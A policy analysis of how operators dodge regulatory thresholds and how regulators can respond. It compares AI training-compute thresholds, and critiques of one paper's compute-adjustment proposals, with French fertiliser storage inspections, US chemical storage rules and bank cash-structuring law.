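*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute certain techniques save and suggests adjusting the count or the threshold to match. President Biden's order still set the American threshold when the paper was written, but its proposals could apply to the current laws.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed adjustment |
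|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute noticeably improves a model | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to 10 times less compute | Cut the threshold to a tenth, or regulate every student of a teacher above the threshold |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20–76% less compute | Cut the threshold to between a fifth and a half |
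| Using more compute to answer each request | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure doesn't hold for models near today's thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that 14.4% more compute would reduce a model's loss by 2%, which they take as the smallest improvement one can reliably detect. They treat the whole loss as reducible with more compute. But in the DeepMind formula used earlier, 1.69 of the loss remains however much compute is used. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total loss is 1.845, so only 0.155 can shrink.

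Training that model on 15% more tokens would lower its loss by about 0.003, or 0.17%. A 2% reduction would take nearly nine times as many tokens. The rule can also miss important changes, because a small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that did this with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Europe, California and New York avoid the problem by setting no minimum share for the fine-tuning they count.

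One of the paper's examples is also wrong. It suggests that the 15% rule would bring a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations over the American threshold of 10^26, but adding 15% gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. The original model would need about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for an extra 15% to reach the threshold.

The tenfold saving for learning from another model is based on a mix of measures. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily match its teacher or take proportionally less compute to train. The best distilled models in the paper's chart matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A tenfold adjustment would lower the European threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP, which would cover both Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V3. A 2.5-fold adjustment would lower it to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cover neither model.

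Distillation is now so common that a lower threshold for distilled models might apply to most new models. Lawmakers who want that result could lower the general threshold instead. The paper's alternative, regulating student models whose teacher models exceed the threshold, doesn't depend on an uncertain conversion. It resembles New York's abandoned clause and would need a similar minimum size, or it would cover thousands of tiny models.

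The estimates for enlarging a model come largely from BERT-Base, GPT-2 and other small systems. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the model in the invented project, so the same percentages may not apply at that scale. Under the European guidelines, the compute used to build the smaller starting model already counts toward the total, which addresses part of the concern.

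The proposal about answering requests fits current models worst. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, which can substitute for some extra training. Pistillo and Villalobos were right to expect this to become more important, but their baseline is about 10^11 operations per request for a model trained with 10^24 operations. A model of that size uses roughly that much to write a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use about 1,000 times the baseline, so the proposal, read literally, would multiply the model's training total by about 100.

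Their worked example has a similar problem, since it describes a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three factors of ten when it is four. Even with a corrected baseline, the total counted under the law would change from one request to the next, because users can often choose how long a model works on an answer. Regulators could measure the effect more directly by testing the finished model at its longest setting.

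## How can regulators detect avoidance or make it less worthwhile?

To detect avoidance, a regulator has to know roughly how much each operator holds. French officials often don't know this about fertiliser. *Gestion des risques liés à la présence d’ammonitrates dans les ports maritimes* reports that a 2021 search of the national database found 419 ammonium nitrate sites that only had to file a declaration and had no other activity under stricter control. A private body approved by the state should check each of these sites every five years, which means about 84 checks a year. The approved bodies reported about ten a year, a rate at which each site would be checked once every 42 years on average.

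Some warehouse operators seemed sincerely surprised to learn that the checks existed. State inspectors don't make up for missed checks, because they normally visit a declared site only after an accident, a complaint or a warning from an approved body about a persistent fault. Approved bodies can't give that warning about sites they have never visited.

The figure of 419 is uncertain. Local government offices used to handle declarations and didn't always enter them in the national database, and operators often forget to report that they have stopped storing fertiliser. Several port warehouses that the inspectorates visited no longer held any ammonium nitrate, though the database still listed them as storing it. The problem may not be expensive to fix, since the inspectors' office in Moselle updated its records with the help of an intern.

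In *L'encadrement et le contrôle des installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement* (2021), France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found similar weaknesses on farms, mostly livestock farms. It described unreliable counts of declared sites, failures in the checks by approved bodies, and penalties too rare and too small to deter anyone. It put the number of regulated installations of all kinds at about 500,000, of which only 41,000 needed more than a declaration. The Inspection des installations classées (2025) counted 24,514 visits in 2024, enough to reach about one installation in twenty even if none was visited twice.

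### The river port at Elbeuf

At Elbeuf, on the Seine, barges unload 17,000 tonnes of high-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser a year, as much as some French seaports handle. No state service knew about it until the inspectorates investigated, so nobody had set safety conditions or checked the work. The barges also unload the fertiliser loose, which the downstream ports of Rouen and Le Havre ban.

The inspectorates say that people who know the trade can exploit gaps in the rules. They give no evidence that anyone chose Elbeuf to do so, and it may have been chosen because it is close to the customers. No quantity threshold was involved, because the storage rules do not cover cargo in transit at any tonnage. But a regulator that can overlook 17,000 tonnes a year is unlikely to notice that a merchant has cut a stock from 510 tonnes to 490.

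Officials sometimes collect the right information but don't keep it. Boats carrying dangerous goods on the French Rhine must report to a control centre near Strasbourg. The centre doesn't store the reports, so nobody can use them to add up a year's traffic.

### Four years of inspections

After the Beirut explosion, the French government made ammonium nitrate a national inspection priority. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Actions nationales 2022 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2021) asked for three inspections in each department in 2022, preferably between November and March, when stocks are highest. But regions could choose to inspect pipelines or metal-treatment workshops instead of fertiliser. Even if every region of metropolitan France had chosen fertiliser, there would have been fewer than 300 inspections.

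The government doesn't seem to have published national figures for the campaigns of 2021 to 2024. The widespread breaches that Pascal and colleagues report could be anything from a missing sign to an illegal stock. Reports on individual sites give a better idea of what an inspection can detect.

In April 2024 inspectors arrived unannounced at a farm cooperative near Poitiers, as part of a regional search for illegal fertiliser stores. According to DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2024), they found 517 tonnes of loose high-grade fertiliser and 860 tonnes of other kinds, and concluded that the site was within its declared limits. But they could not establish how much regulated fertiliser was in one building, and gave the cooperative 15 days to supply the figure. Their conclusion was therefore provisional, because compliance with a threshold depends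 on that quantity. The visit also came after the winter peak.

Stock records are more useful than a single day's count. DREAL Centre-Val de Loire's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2022) explains that inspectors visited a depot at Mer, on the Loire, in February 2022 partly to work out from its records which level of regulation actually applied. Giving operators little or no notice of inspections also helps. Inspectors announced a 2024 visit to a fertiliser blender in Alsace about three weeks ahead, which is long enough for an operator to move several lorryloads of stock elsewhere, though nothing suggests that this one did.

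Operators don't always fix the faults that inspectors find. Géorisques' *Visite d'inspection du 08/02/2022* describes an unannounced visit to a store at Vieuvicq, near Chartres, where faults found the previous October were still uncorrected.

One part of the 2022 instructions dealt with a form of splitting, though the ministry had the Rouen fire in mind. Inspectors were to finish a three-year programme of visits to every regulated installation within 100 metres of a Seveso site, paying special attention to those that had only filed a declaration. Such visits could reveal two neighbouring stocks that the law counts separately, but not two adjacent 750-tonne sheds with no Seveso site nearby.

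### Mistakes that look like avoidance

An operator missing from a register may have miscounted its stock rather than deliberately avoided regulation. EPA's *Risks of Improper Storage of Hazardous Chemicals at Chemical Warehouses* (2021), an alert based on inspections across the United States, lists common failings at warehouses and distributors. Many had filed no risk management plan, often because their inventory systems didn't flag that a stock had passed the threshold. The alert gives no percentage, so it doesn't show how common honest error is compared with avoidance.

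The rules for counting chemicals toward a threshold are easy to misapply. For hydrofluoric acid above a certain strength, only the hydrogen fluoride in the solution counts toward the 1,000-pound threshold, so a warehouse needs about 1,429 pounds of a 70% solution to reach it. For the most flammable mixtures, the whole weight counts. Suppose a distributor has 16,000 pounds of such a mixture, half of it propane. If it wrongly applies the rule for hydrofluoric acid, it will record 8,000 pounds and believe it is under the 10,000-pound threshold. An outsider who compared the 8,000 pounds recorded with the 16,000 pounds in storage might suspect the distributor of lying.

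Roberts Chemical, a Massachusetts company, stored 27,467 pounds of ethyl ether without a risk management plan. It pleaded guilty to knowingly violating the Clean Air Act and paid a $200,000 fine. Even though this was plain non-compliance, at nearly three times the threshold, EPA needed a criminal investigation to establish what the company knew.

EPA recommends inventory software that flags a chemical when it reaches a threshold. The software would also help a manager who wants to stop at 9,900 pounds. But it would leave a dated record of the stock, and a company that ignored the warning could not claim it did not know. EPA also reduces penalties for companies that promptly find, report and correct their own violations. This gives honest operators a reason to come forward and leaves inspectors more time to look for violations that companies do not report.

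### Who can check a compute figure?

AI regulators have far fewer cases to check than chemical regulators do. Even if the number of models above the European threshold has tripled since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, a small office could review them all. But developers supply the compute figures. California's transparency reports don't have to include them, and a developer that considers itself below 10^26 operations publishes no report under the law.

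The Commission's AI Office can now evaluate a model directly, but tests of a finished model don't reveal how many operations its training took. To work that out, officials need training logs, chip counts and bills. The Office can demand such documents and fine a company that gives misleading answers, but it is publicly known to have used only one of its powers, the requests for information that Mätzler describes.

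A bill from a cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres, would give officials a second record, one the developer didn't write. In the earlier example, 4,000 chips running for 60 days at 40% of their top speed performed 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The bill would show 5.76 million chip-hours but not how fast the chips ran. The same chip-hours would come to 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of top speed and 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, at 50%. Officials could therefore use the bill to catch a developer that had hidden half its chips, but if the total was within a few per cent of the threshold, they would have to read the logs.

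Neither the EU AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require cloud companies to report customers who train large models. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024, but it covered only foreign customers and never took effect. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

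A developer could avoid cloud reporting by renting half its chips from each of two companies. A regulator that received both reports could add them together, provided both companies had to report at well below the full threshold. Cloud reporting would not cover developers that own their data centres. For them, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun short stretches of the training to check the developer's account. This would require changes to the chips' software and a right to enter data centres, which seems a lot to ask over a 4% dispute but might be worthwhile for detecting larger lies.

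For livestock, France's Cour des comptes has recommended a cheaper version of the second record. Farmers declare how many animals they keep, and a separate national database tracks the animals. The auditors wanted inspectors to have immediate access to that database so that they could compare the two. Fertiliser sellers' delivery records could serve the same purpose. For example, a cooperative that received 900 tonnes in December and sold nothing before February can't have held only 480 tonnes in January.

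### Duties that rise in steps

Better detection only helps against operators who break the law. Those who lawfully stay below a threshold will keep doing so as long as it is worthwhile. Regulators can weaken the incentive by making the increase in requirements at each threshold smaller.

In the earlier warehouse example, duties costing €20,000 a year began at 1,250 tonnes. Suppose instead that they were added in four steps of €5,000, at 1,250, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tonnes. Suppose also that without any rule there would be 10 warehouses in every 50-tonne band.

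| | One step of €20,000 | Four steps of €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Range above each step in which operators cut back | 200 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Warehouses that cut back, in total | 40 | 80 |
| Duties each one avoids | €20,000 | €5,000 |
| Duties avoided in total | €800,000 | €400,000 |

The graduated rule halves the total amount of duty avoided, even though more operators stop just below a threshold, because each gives up at most 100 tonnes and still has every duty from the steps below. Anyone who judges the rule by counting these operators will think it has failed. The rule does weaken protection around some sites, since a merchant with 1,600 tonnes used to have all the duties and now has half of them. To avoid this, the regulator would have to start the first step lower, which would add duties for smaller merchants, who will object.

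Some duties are also hard to scale down. Inspectors can visit a site half as often, but a partial hazard analysis is of little use. Similarly, much of the cost of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is the same whether it was trained with 5 × 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

French experience suggests another objection, that a new step achieves nothing if nobody enforces it. France already has several levels of control, and at the lowest, approved bodies do about an eighth of the checks. The inspectorates suggested moving small high-grade stores up to registration, a simplified permit that puts a site on the state inspectors' schedule, with a visit at least every seven years. Covering all 419 sites would take about 60 visits a year, or 0.2% of the visits made in 2024. The inspectorates also thought existing stores could be made to declare themselves again, with a recent check report attached,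 to keep their rights, which would clean up the register.

### A lower threshold for notification

Requiring an operator only to notify the authorities imposes very little burden and removes most of the reason to hide. It also fills the gap in the data by adding sites just below the main threshold to the register.

The inspectorates suggested a threshold of 50 or 100 tonnes for declaring high-grade fertiliser in France. Declaration brings building rules and a check every five years, and even the ministry's milder proposal of 150 tonnes met strong resistance. The inspectorates also warned that if checks on declared stores became stricter without any relief for medium-grade fertiliser, cooperatives might stop storing it, and the fertiliser would move to farms, where there are fewer rules and hardly any inspections. For example, 400 tonnes at one cooperative could become 20 tonnes in each of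 20 barns.

That warning is convincing for expensive duties but much less so for a form, because no cooperative would close a store to avoid sending one. The harder problem is that companies fail to send forms or keep them up to date. American companies that store hazardous chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, must already send an inventory to state and local officials and the fire service every year. When inspectors visited N&D Transportation's warehouse in Rhode Island in 2018, the emergency services seemed largely unaware of many of the chemicals inside, and N&D had not filed complete inventories on time. The company paid a penalty of $314,658 in 2021. A lower notification threshold therefore needs some spot checks, and probably an expiry date so that old entries are removed automatically.

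For AI, the EU could ask developers to notify the AI Office when a model's training compute reaches, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus would both have exceeded that level. The Office could keep the figures confidential, since developers might object that they reveal something about their methods to competitors. Many developers at this level already have to record the figure in their technical documentation. After a few years, the Office would have exact figures on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, which no outsider has now, and could test properly for bunching just below that threshold.

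### Counting what a developer spends

A regulator could also impose duties on companies instead of on individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and suggested that total spending on AI research and development could determine which companies are covered. Under such a rule, ending a training run a trillion tokens early wouldn't change a developer's legal status. Splitting the work into ten runs or moving compute from training to synthetic data wouldn't help either, because the spending would still count toward the company's total.

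Total spending also includes much that a compute threshold misses. Thomson Reuters' whole project, for example, cost nearly ninety times as much as its final training run. A revenue test like California's is a weaker substitute because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and spend them on a powerful model before it sells anything.

The main objection to a spending threshold is that spending is an even worse indicator of danger than compute. A company may spend heavily on warehouse robots without building a model that could help anyone make a weapon, while a small team can build a capable model for little money by starting from an openly released one. Lawmakers could exclude the robot company by requiring both high spending and at least one large model. That would not cover the small team, so a spending threshold would also need a backstop for low-cost but capable models, such as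 the EU's power to designate them.

Companies can also manipulate their accounts. They can book researchers' pay as product support, or buy computing from a sister company at a low price. The Finnish rule described earlier used an accounting figure, yearly depreciation, and firms still avoided crossing the threshold. But auditors already examine the accounts of most companies large enough to matter, and tax authorities have long experience with prices between sister companies. Counting spending across the whole corporate group and averaging it over three years would remove the easiest tricks. A company that really cut its AI research by $50 million to stay below the threshold would lose a lot of research to avoid a few million dollars in compliance costs.

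Counting a company's stock across the whole country would suit chemicals badly. It would treat a cooperative with fifty distant depots as if it stored everything at one site, although no single accident could involve more than one depot.

### Banning splitting outright

American cash-reporting law is the strictest about splitting. Banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and they must add together any same-day deposits by one customer that they know about. Since 1986 it has also been a crime, called structuring, to break up cash transactions to avoid the report. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday commits this crime if they split the money to avoid the report, even if they earned it honestly, but not if they were simply depositing the week's takings as they came in.

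Structuring is an offence only if the person meant to avoid a report, and the courts had to decide whether the person must also know that structuring is illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 gambling debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He clearly meant to avoid the report, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew of the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

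That made the law easier to enforce, including against people whose money was legal. Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa, kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that this saved the bank paperwork. In 2013 tax officials seized about $33,000 from her account, which they later returned. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine cases out of ten. Since 2019, Congress has allowed the tax authority to make such seizures only if the money came from crime or the deposits were meant to conceal a crime.

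Nobody knows how many people have been deterred by the ban on deliberately keeping bank deposits below the reporting threshold, because people who obey it leave no record of having been deterred. The ban does show that enforcement requires good evidence of what happened. Banks see every deposit, keep dated records and must report suspicious patterns, so investigators start with that evidence and only have to prove why the customer acted as they did. Fertiliser inspectors and the AI Office rarely have good evidence of what happened.

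A ban modelled on this law would also catch conduct that safety regulators want. A merchant who cuts one stock from 1,400 tonnes to 1,200 reduces the danger a little, and OSHA recommends separating dangerous stocks. The offence would have to cover only splitting a stock into parts that remain close enough to be involved in the same accident. Once lawmakers have defined that, they hardly need the purpose test. They could count two sheds together whenever a fire in one could set off the other, whoever owns them, and nobody would have to guess the merchants' intentions. A merchant might then acquire Seveso duties because a stranger opened a store next door, so lawmakers could limit the rule to companies that share owners, staff or customers' stock, and give existing sites time to adjust.

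For AI training, the EU already comes close to an objective rule of this kind by counting all the compute behind a model's parameters. A purpose test would add most in the United States, where two companies might each do part of the training and deny that they had a shared plan. Contracts and emails could show that the plan existed. It would be safer to start with civil penalties than criminal ones, and to let companies ask the regulator in advance whether an arrangement counts as one training effort.
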